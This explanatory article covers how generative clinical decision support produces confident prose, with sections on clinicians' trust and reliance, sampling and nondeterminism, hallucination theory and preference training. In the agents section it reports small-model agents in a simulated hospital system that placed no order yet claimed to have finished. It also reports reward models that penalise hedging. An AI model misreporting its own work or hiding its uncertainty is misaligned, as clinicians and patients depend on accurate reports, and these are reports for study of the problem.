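# Why generative AI sounds confident and how that affects clinicians' trust in decision support

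## What is generative clinical decision support, and what is calibrated trust?

Generative clinical decision support is software that generates a written answer to a clinician's question about a particular patient. For example, an emergency doctor might type that a 61-year-old man has had severe chest pain for two hours, is sweating, and has a history of high blood pressure, and that his electrocardiogram shows no clear sign of a heart attack. Within seconds, the software generates a paragraph that lists acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle) as the most likely diagnosis and recommends aspirin, an anticoagulant, repeat blood tests for heart damage, and a call to cardiology. This advice may well be right, but a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, can cause the same symptoms, and an anticoagulant could kill a patient who has one. The software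 might generate exactly the same paragraph whether the patient had acute coronary syndrome or a torn aorta.

Generative clinical decision support uses a large language model, or language model for short, which is a program trained on text that produces an answer by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text. Some clinicians use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, while others use products built for medicine. The best known of these in the United States is OpenEvidence. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe it as a web-based tool that takes questions in plain language, including patient details, and returns an answer with references. The company's chief executive prefers to call it a search engine because every answer comes with its sources, but the doctor still reads the answer first.

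### What each kind of tool shows

Clinical decision support is any software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a diagnosis or treatment decision. Most of it does not resemble a chatbot. The simplest kind applies rules that people wrote in advance. For example, if a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and the doctor prescribes a drug that raises the risk of bleeding, a warning appears. The warning may include a grade for how severe the interaction would be, but this grade does not estimate how likely the warning is to be wrong for this patient. When no rule matches, no warning appears, and the doctor cannot tell whether the prescription is safe or the rules have a gap.

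Developers instead train a classifier on data from past patients whose outcomes they know. For a new patient, it computes a score, such as a 22% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician sees the uncertainty as a number, which a hospital can check by counting how many of the patients who scored near 22% developed sepsis. However, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a normally reliable classifier may keep producing confident predictions for a patient unlike those in its training data, with nothing to alert a busy clinician.

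A language model's prose isn't produced by a fixed rule and usually doesn't come with a number, so the only signs of uncertainty are in wording such as "most likely", "consider" or "cannot exclude". This wording, together with any percentage the model gives, is its stated confidence. A language model will usually give a percentage if a user asks for one, though whether the percentage means anything has to be measured. Sam Ashoo, a professor of medicine quoted in epocrates' *Survey* (2026), complained of AI tools that "you are never going to get out of it a measure of uncertainty", which is slightly overstated but right about the ordinary case, in which nobody asks.

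### How many clinicians use these tools

The best recent figures come from the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The most quoted figure is 81%, which the AMA reported under the title *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The title overstates this result, because the 81% covers "awareness or use" and includes the 9% of respondents who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. In the same survey, 72% named at least one use of their own.

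The 72% figure is a poor measure of how many doctors take clinical advice from a language model, because it also covers uses such as billing codes, visit notes and translation. Two of the listed uses are closer to clinical advice. About 39% of physicians used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 12%.

The AMA's categories do not separate general chatbots from medical tools, and on that question the figures come from companies and disagree. The New York Times, in *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026), reported OpenEvidence's own claim that more than half of US physicians use its app regularly. It also cited a 2025 survey by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, in which 45% of 1,000 physicians used the app, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’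 AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* has the opposite order: 83% of 1,165 physicians in seven countries used ChatGPT in March 2026. Differences between countries may explain part of the gap. The categories are also blurring, since many hospitals, as Spichak reported for the medical publisher JMIR, are introducing assistants for physicians that run on general-purpose language models. (The AMA is not a wholly disinterested party either. Its JAMA Network of journals has a content agreement with OpenEvidence.)

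Use was much lower in Britain when researchers last asked, nearly two years ago. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* surveyed 1,005 family doctors in January 2025 and found that 25% used generative AI in their practice. Of those, 27% used it to suggest possible diagnoses, or roughly 7% of the whole sample.

Two vendor surveys seem to conflict on whether clinicians trust these tools. EBSCO, which sells decision support, commissioned a survey of 1,000 US clinicians and reported that 80% trust clinical guidance from healthcare-specific AI tools. Epocrates, which makes a medical reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians and found that 82% cited lack of trust as a problem. The surveys asked different questions about different tools. Surprisingly, the share citing lack of trust in the epocrates survey was higher, at 89%, among clinicians who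 were actively using AI.

### Trust and reliance

Clinicians can use a tool and complain that they cannot trust it without contradicting themselves, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See (2004) drew this distinction in *Trust in automation*, a review that ranged from autopilots to paper mills. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In a clinic, reliance means acting on the tool's advice. Workload, time and confidence in one's own judgement also affect whether someone relies on a tool. A doctor may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or distrust it but still follow its advice to repeat a blood test because the test is cheap and she would probably have ordered it anyway.

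Trust in an AI system is only loosely related to reliance on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their trust in an AI system and their intention to rely on it correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), but explained only about 18% of the variation in that behavior. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance directly, and argue that trust ratings cannot replace such measurements. This seems right, but 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the review is weak evidence about doctors.

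Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers do not fully agree on how to count them. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is wrong, the tool gives the same wrong diagnosis, and she keeps it. This is over-reliance under the traditional scheme, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares with alternatives. A newer scheme excludes the case because nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the tool or on herself.

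Much of the worry about over-reliance concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her to. If the man with chest pain has a torn aorta, giving him the anticoagulant is an error of commission. Failing to order the scan that would have shown the tear, because the paragraph did not mention the aorta, is an error of omission. Experiments have found omission errors with drug alerts. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* missed more prescribing errors when an alert failed to appear than when they had no alert system. *Black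 Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultation, predicted that language models would lead clinicians into both types of error.

Omissions are probably harder to notice in prose than in a system of drug alerts, where the doctor at least knows when no alert has appeared. A language model nearly always produces a paragraph, and a list of four possible diagnoses looks complete even when it should have included a fifth.

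Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is the habit of monitoring a reliable system poorly. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that clinicians who work with AI increasingly review its output instead of producing their own, and that a tool that rarely errs may make them less likely to catch the errors it does make.

### Calibrated trust and model calibration

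Too much trust and too little both do harm, so the usual aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the tool's actual accuracy on the case at hand. This is easily confused with model calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers can measure model calibration without involving clinicians, whereas calibrated trust depends on how a person responds to the software. A hurried doctor might ignore a model's confidence percentages even if they were perfectly accurate. Conversely, a doctor who had used a model for a year might have learned that it is good on drug doses and poor on rashes, even if it sounded equally sure about everything.

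The words "on the case at hand" matter because a tool's accuracy can vary between kinds of cases. For example, if a tool is right 95% of the time on common conditions and 50% of the time on rare ones, and there are two common cases for every rare one, its overall accuracy is 80%. A doctor who gives every answer 80% trust is well calibrated on average, but she trusts the tool too little on common conditions and far too much on rare ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A hospital that tells its staff "this tool is 80% accurate" helps them calibrate their average trust but doesn't improve its resolution.

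### Counting good and bad reliance

Whether trust is calibrated shows up in behaviour, in which advice people take and which they refuse. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for this. Each participant answers alone, sees the tool's advice, and then gives a final answer. The measures use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

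- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the tool right, the share in which the clinician switched to the tool's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the clinician was first right and the tool wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

A perfect score is 100% on both. Here is an invented set of 100 decisions:

| First answer | Tool's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
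|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All cases | | 100 | 82 | 18 |

Working alone, the clinicians were right in 65 cases (55 + 10). With the tool they were right in 82. RAIR is 24 out of 30, or 80%. RSR is 3 out of 10, or 30%: when the clinicians were right and the tool was wrong, they gave up the right answer seven times in ten. Average accuracy still rose by 17 points, because the gain depends on how many cases sit in each row as well as on how well people behave in them:

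Change in right answers = (RAIR × 30) − ((1 − RSR) × 10) = 24 − 7 = 17

If the tool corrects clinicians often enough, their average accuracy will rise no matter how badly they resist its errors. A clinician who copied the tool every time would score 85, three points more than the group in the table, with an RSR of zero. Anyone who judged by average accuracy alone would have to recommend copying. A clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would score 95. Schemmer and colleagues set a lower standard than that, and count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the tool together do better than either does alone. The invented group doesn't meet this standard, because it scored 82 and the tool alone scored 85.

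Real results can follow the same pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, so the physicians could to some degree tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but they still abandoned their own answer in about a third of the cases where they had been right and the model wrong.

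That last figure comes from only 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Any study of a good tool has this problem, because a more accurate tool gives fewer wrong answers with which to test whether people resist them. Experimenters can get around it by planting errors. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews and chose the reviews so that half the tool's advice was wrong, although its normal accuracy was 86%. Without explanations from the tool, RSR was 72% and RAIR only 30%, so participants mostly under-relied on the tool. But people may treat a tool that is wrong half the time differently from one they would use in practice.

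Both measures are also based on results, so a doctor who sensibly follows a tool that is nearly always right, and meets one of its rare undetectable errors, lowers her RSR just as a careless doctor would. Schemmer and colleagues accept that such random errors make a score of 100% unattainable. A more practical limit is that both measures need the doctor's own answer from before she sees the tool's advice. The doctor with the chest-pain patient may have asked the language model before forming a view, in which case she has no earlier judgement to keep or abandon.

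## How does a language model produce a fluent answer, and why can a repeat run differ?

If the doctor with the chest-pain patient typed the same question into a new chat, she would almost certainly get a differently worded paragraph, and it might list a different diagnosis first. Both paragraphs would be well written, and neither would show that the other was possible. The answers can differ because a language model generates text one small piece at a time, usually with a random draw at each step.

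### From the question to the next token

The software first cuts the doctor's question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Pain" may be a single token, while "pericarditis" may take several. The software then converts the tokens to numbers and runs them through the model, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings the developers fixed during training. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next in the text.

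In an invented example, a model has generated the words "The most likely diagnosis is" and scores four possible continuations: 2.0 for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), 1.4 for pneumonia, 0.3 for pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), and −0.5 for acid reflux. The example treats each diagnosis as one token and includes only these four, whereas a real diagnosis often takes several tokens and would compete with thousands of other tokens.

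Scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the software converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the version that includes a temperature setting:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the four scores are 7.39, 4.06, 1.35 and 0.61, which add up to about 13.4. The probability of pulmonary embolism is 7.39 / 13.4, or about 0.55.

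The temperature controls how strongly a difference in score affects probability. Pulmonary embolism scores 0.6 points higher than pneumonia, so it is exp(0.6 / T) times as probable. That is 1.8 times at a temperature of 1 and 3.3 times at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, while raising it spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

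Many systems then remove the least probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a widely used method called nucleus sampling, which most software calls top-p. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p set to 0.8, pulmonary embolism alone (0.55) is not enough, but pulmonary embolism and pneumonia together reach 0.85, so the software discards the other two diagnoses.

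| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | T = 1 with top-p of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Pneumonia | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Pericarditis | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reflux | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Finally, the software makes a weighted random draw. With the probabilities in the last column, it picks pulmonary embolism about 65 times in 100 and pneumonia about 35 times. If five doctors each submitted the same question once, the chance that both diagnoses would appear somewhere among their five answers is

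1 − 0.65⁵ − 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.88

At a temperature of 0.5 with the same top-p, the chance would still be about 73%.

The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Every token after the diagnosis therefore depends on which diagnosis was drawn. After "pneumonia", the text will most likely cover antibiotics and a chest X-ray, while after "pulmonary embolism" it will most likely cover anticoagulants and a scan of the lungs. A single draw can change the whole plan, and the rest of the paragraph will support whichever diagnosis the doctor sees.

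Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, measured how strongly a conclusion already in the text can steer what follows. They asked language models whether a cancer drug suited a patient whose tumour had a genetic change that a curated database lists as causing resistance to the drug. In cases where GPT-4o had confirmed the resistance when asked separately, its answers still endorsed the drug 60.5% of the time. Endorsement fell to 0.9% when the researchers quoted the model's own conclusion in the prompt, and rose to 95.2% when they told it that it had reached the opposite conclusion. The false conclusion affected Claude Opus 5, a newer model, much less, raising endorsement from 9.9% to 17.6%. This evidence is indirect because the conclusion came from the researchers' prompt rather than a random draw, but a model processes a token it has just generated in much the same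 way as a token in the prompt.

### Why the prose is fluent whether or not it is true

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text. At each position, the software computes probabilities for the next token, then adjusts the model's settings slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Almost all of this text is grammatical, and most medical text is written in a professional style, so a model that predicts it well gives high probabilities to grammatical, professional continuations.

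A language model learns facts only indirectly, by learning to predict text. If most medical authors write that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, the true continuation is also the common one, and a model that predicts text well will usually get it right. The same is true of many textbook facts. But although the training data contains a vast number of examples of how doctors word a diagnosis, it doesn't include what is wrong with the particular patient a doctor is asking about.

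Grammar also constrains nearly every token, but whether the answer fits the facts of the case may depend on only a few. The word "syndrome" is almost certain to follow "acute coronary", while dozens of conditions could grammatically follow "The most likely diagnosis is". Holtzman and colleagues found both patterns: at some points one or a few tokens had nearly all the probability, and at others it was spread over many. Any of the four diagnoses in the worked example would make a grammatical sentence, but at most one can be the most likely for this patient.

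Fluency once depended on getting the sampling right. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When their software searched for the most probable continuation as a whole, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When it drew from the full vocabulary, it produced nonsense such as "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'" Each of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens had a tiny probability, but together they came up often enough to make the text incoherent. The researchers designed top-p to exclude these unlikely tokens.

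However, top-p removes improbable tokens, and an improbable diagnosis can be correct. In the worked example, the setting cut the probability of "pericarditis" from 0.10 to zero, so the model could not produce it as the next token even if the patient had pericarditis. The same would happen to the token for a torn aorta if its score were low. A real answer might still mention the missing condition later, in a list of alternatives. But top-p can filter out a rare and dangerous diagnosis along with nonsense, and the omission will not make the answer any less fluent.

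The most important point for a clinician is that the sentence reads the same however probable its diagnosis was. Had the score for pulmonary embolism been 4.7 instead of 2.0, its probability would have been about 0.95 instead of 0.55. In both cases the doctor reads "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism". The software computed the probability on the way to the sentence, but an ordinary chat window doesn't show it. (Nor is it the probability that the patient has an embolism. It is the probability of the next piece of text, and a model might divide it between several wordings of the same diagnosis, such as "PE" and "a clot in the lung".)

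Random sampling explains why answers vary, but it doesn't cause the confident tone. A model that always took the most probable token would generate "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism" every time, and would sound just as sure. In the example, the model generated the confident words "The most likely diagnosis is" before it picked a diagnosis. Whether a model tends to generate those words or "This could be several things" depends largely on its training.

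### Why answers can vary even at temperature 0

At a temperature of 0, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. Repeated runs of the same question should then give identical answers, but they often differ with hosted models, which run on a company's servers and answer many people at once.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and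 it may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Another user's question, sent at the same moment, can therefore change the last digits of the scores for the doctor's answer.

Such a small change would make no difference in the worked example, where 2.0 is far ahead of 1.4. It can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, and a long answer has many places where that can happen. Once one token differs, every later token is calculated from a different text.

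Researchers at Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. From the 103rd token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

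The same effect occurs with medical prompts. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on their own computer and always chose the most likely token. When they sent one request at a time, 20 identical calls gave 20 identical answers in each of 12 test conditions. When they sent other requests at the same time, four of the 12 conditions gave more than one answer. For one prompt, which asked for the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, the answers recommended the same action but gave different kinds of shock as the reason.

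In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran models and reasoning methods 30 times each on tasks such as mathematics, coding and science questions. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. They concluded that the choice of tokens could not be the main cause, on the grounds that it is fully deterministic at temperature 0. Their measurements are useful, but this inference is too strong, because the choice of tokens on a hosted model isn't fully deterministic at temperature 0, and rounding could account for at least some of the variation.

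### How much clinical answers change

Most of the variation between runs is in the wording. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts in 120 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that small open models nearly always reworded their answers to medical questions. The meaning stayed close, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But a score for a whole answer can stay high even when the one word that changes is the drug or dose in a prescription.

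Ashrafi and Daneshjou avoided this problem by comparing decisions. In their study of drug resistance, they ran four models three times on each case at a temperature of 1 and checked whether each answer endorsed the drug. All three answers agreed in 88.8% of the resistance cases for GPT-4.1, 80.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 80.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 75.6% for GPT-4o. Each model's overall endorsement rate varied by no more than 4.8 points across the runs. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in about a quarter of the cases, but its endorsement rates stayed close, at 52.9%, 52.2% and 51.9%, because the changes in one direction nearly cancelled out those in the other.

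A hospital that tested GPT-4o twice on these cases would conclude that it was very stable. But a doctor who reads only one answer about her patient can't tell whether that answer would change on a repeat run. Ashrafi and Daneshjou make the same point, and warn that anyone who treats a single answer as definitive for a patient is exposed to this variation between runs.

Disagreement between runs can be a useful warning, but an answer can be wrong even when every run agrees. GPT-4o must have endorsed the drug in all three runs in at least 36% of the resistance cases, even if every divided case had gone two to one in favour of the drug. Not all of these endorsements are clear errors, since many entries in the database rest on weak evidence. A second database assessed 175 of the 312 resistance cases and confirmed the resistance in only 41 of them.

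In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each general-knowledge multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same choice at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.7, the small model Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 25% of the questions, yet its accuracy averaged 52% and varied by only about half a percentage point from run to run. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 96% of the questions, but consistently wrong on 17% of all questions. A doctor who repeats a question may therefore see the answer change less often with a larger model, but repeating it will also expose fewer of the model's errors.

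### When the model places the order

A difference between runs has more direct consequences when the software acts on its own output. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested agents, which are language models connected to other software so they can carry out tasks. The agents could look up patients, record observations, and order drugs, tests and referrals in a simulated hospital record system. The researchers ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs.

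With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed an order or recorded an entry at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks. In all 43, its submissions differed between runs. In 26, it submitted something on some runs and nothing on others, and in 28, clinical content such as a code, recorded value, drug or dose changed. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number), another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower one), and a third entered 77 under the diastolic code.

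The missing orders would be hard for a busy clinician to notice. Across the 26 tasks with missing orders, the agent submitted nothing in 72 runs but reported that it had finished in 61 of them. Submitting nothing was sometimes correct, because some tasks called for an order only if a laboratory value was low or out of date. But the correct action was the same in all five runs of a task, so if the agent submitted an order in some runs and nothing in others, at least one of those runs was wrong.

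These rates do not apply to leading models. Bellibatlu and colleagues used two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and compressed them to fit on a single consumer graphics card. Both failed most of the tasks. Neither agent succeeded on all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered, so the experiment shows that weak agents fail inconsistently but does not settle whether strong agents' orders vary even when they succeed. The other model, Qwen3-4B, was steadier at the same temperature. Its orders differed between runs in 10 of 20 tasks, mostly in where the agent sent them, and never in their clinical content.

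Lowering the temperature reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. At a temperature of 0.05, Llama's orders still differed between runs in 11 of the 21 tasks in which it placed any, although none of the differences affected clinical content. The benchmark's scores would not have shown much of this variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, all five runs failed even though the agent had done different things in them.

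### What reasoning before the answer changes

Many newer models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. They produce it token by token, like any other text, and it becomes part of the input for the final answer. For the chest-pain patient, the reasoning might compare his symptoms with several diagnoses and reject some of them. This lets the model mention the aorta before it generates a diagnosis, which it can't do if the diagnosis is among its first words.

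The working also makes runs diverge earlier, before the model states its diagnosis. Suppose the working ends in favour of pulmonary embolism on 65% of runs and pneumonia on 35%. When the model reaches the words "The most likely diagnosis is", the next token may have a probability near 1 in every run, because the working has already determined it. Someone who looked only at that probability would miss the disagreement between runs.

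Reasoning doesn't make a model's answers stable. Potatmitis and colleagues found that repeated runs could follow different reasoning steps and reach different answers. More reasoning increased the cost without reliably improving the answers, and did little to reduce the variation. None of their tasks was medical.

Users also have less control over these models. Ashrafi and Daneshjou report that the reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5 do not accept a temperature setting. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes the error message programmers get when they try to set one, which gives the default of 1 as the only allowed value.

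*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on reasoning with health questions, although the questions came from patients, not clinicians. The researchers submitted 50 questions three times each to GPT-5.3 Instant, which answered without reasoning, and to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasoned at length and could search the web. Every run started in a fresh session, because an earlier answer in the same chat becomes part of the input and can influence the next one. They then listed the clinical concepts that each answer added to the question, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals, and compared the lists. Of all the concepts in either of two answers to the same question, about 65% appeared in both for GPT-5.3 and about 62% for GPT-5.4. At 62%, two answers that each added seven concepts would share between five and six.

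The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in other ways and only one searched the web. But even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4, a leading model of spring 2026, still varied from run to run in what it mentioned. Its sources varied far more. Only 17 to 18% of the web pages cited across two answers appeared in both, so a doctor who repeated her question would mostly have new references to check.

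## Why does a model sound sure when it is wrong?

A language model's tone depends mostly on its training, which usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts existing text well. In post-training, they reward it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Both stages can make the model sound sure, and neither reliably makes it sound less sure when it is wrong.

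### Imitation of textbooks and case reports

People who write textbooks, guidelines and case reports mostly write about what they know. An author who describes the pain of pericarditis as sharp and worse when lying flat has no reason to add that she may be mistaken. Doctors usually write up a torn aorta after a scan has shown the tear, and they give the hours of doubt before the scan a sentence or two at most.

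In medical writing, a confident tone is some evidence that the author knows the subject, because an author who didn't know would probably have hedged or written nothing. A model learns the tone as a pattern of words, without the knowledge behind it. After training on enough sentences like "drug A raises the blood level of drug B by 40%", it can generate a similar one about two drugs that nobody has studied together.

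In a non-medical example from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, though ChatGPT's answer resembles an engineering term. The researchers point out that grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that a model can learn, whereas one-off details don't.

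Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because medical authors also write "may", "possibly" and "cannot exclude". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families at different stages of training. The pretrained models produced hedges more often than expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain", while the models also trained on human preferences showed the opposite pattern.

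### Why pretraining produces false statements

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods in the training data. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would lead to hallucinations even if every sentence in the training data were true.

Their argument compares generating text with judging it. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training data and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if an examiner marks a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The researchers prove that

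error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, which is often tiny compared with the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training data. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. If both corrections are negligible and the model misclassifies 10% of the test, at least 20% of the text it generates will contain errors.

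The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. If the examiner marks an error as valid, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Errors make up half the test in equal shares, so each one accounts for only 1/(2|E|) of it. The mistake therefore counts at least twice as much in generation as on the test.

Suppose instead that the examiner marks a valid text as an error because the model gives it too little probability. When δ is small, the total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold must still roughly match the total below the threshold in the training data. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so nearly all the rest goes to errors.

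The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. Country capitals appear often in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, and nothing else in the data would help a model work it out. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

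Facts that appear only once in the training data help predict a model's errors because they indicate how many facts the data missed altogether. A model could memorize the facts it saw, so its errors fall mainly on those it never saw. Similarly, a birdwatcher who records 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species on her list, should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. Alan Turing devised this estimate.

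### A rare drug interaction

Suppose a doctor asks a pretrained model by what percentage an antifungal drug raises the blood level of a new cancer drug. Suppose also that 20% of the statements about such increases in its training data concern a pair of drugs that appears only once, perhaps in a single case report. The rule suggests that the model would get at least about 20% of these questions wrong. It would rarely be wrong about warfarin and other much-discussed drugs. Most of its errors would be about pairs that nobody had written about, but it would word those answers the same way.

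However, the 20% is only a rule of thumb here. The full bound is

error rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. With a hundred million examples, the third term is about 1.5 percentage points. With a million it is about 12 points, and with 10,000 it is about 90, so the bound guarantees nothing for a small topic taken on its own. It also guarantees nothing for a question such as "Do these drugs interact?", which has only one wrong answer and makes 2/|E| equal to 2.

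The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is only partly true of drug interactions. Many drugs interact because the same liver enzyme breaks them down, and a model that had learned this could get some unseen pairs right. On the other hand, the theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and that users ask questions like those in the data. Neither is true in practice, so actual error rates could well be higher than the bound.

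In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the co-author Santosh Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between errors and facts that appear only once in the training data. They acknowledge that this link doesn't easily explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, since other documents usually mention a publication many times. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details and that a database of titles would be more reliable.

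None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering the questions it covers and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would predict ordinary text poorly. Their bound applies only to models that are still calibrated in the sense above, and post-training can weaken that calibration, as it did with GPT-4. The doctor's chatbot has been through post-training, so developers have had a chance to teach it to express doubt.

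### How post-training rewards assurance

Developers commonly collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model scores new answers, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the language model will learn to hedge less, even when hedging would be right.

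Zhou and colleagues gave one publicly available reward model questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reward models usually convert a difference in scores into a predicted preference with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−difference)). With this formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged text would predict that people prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time.

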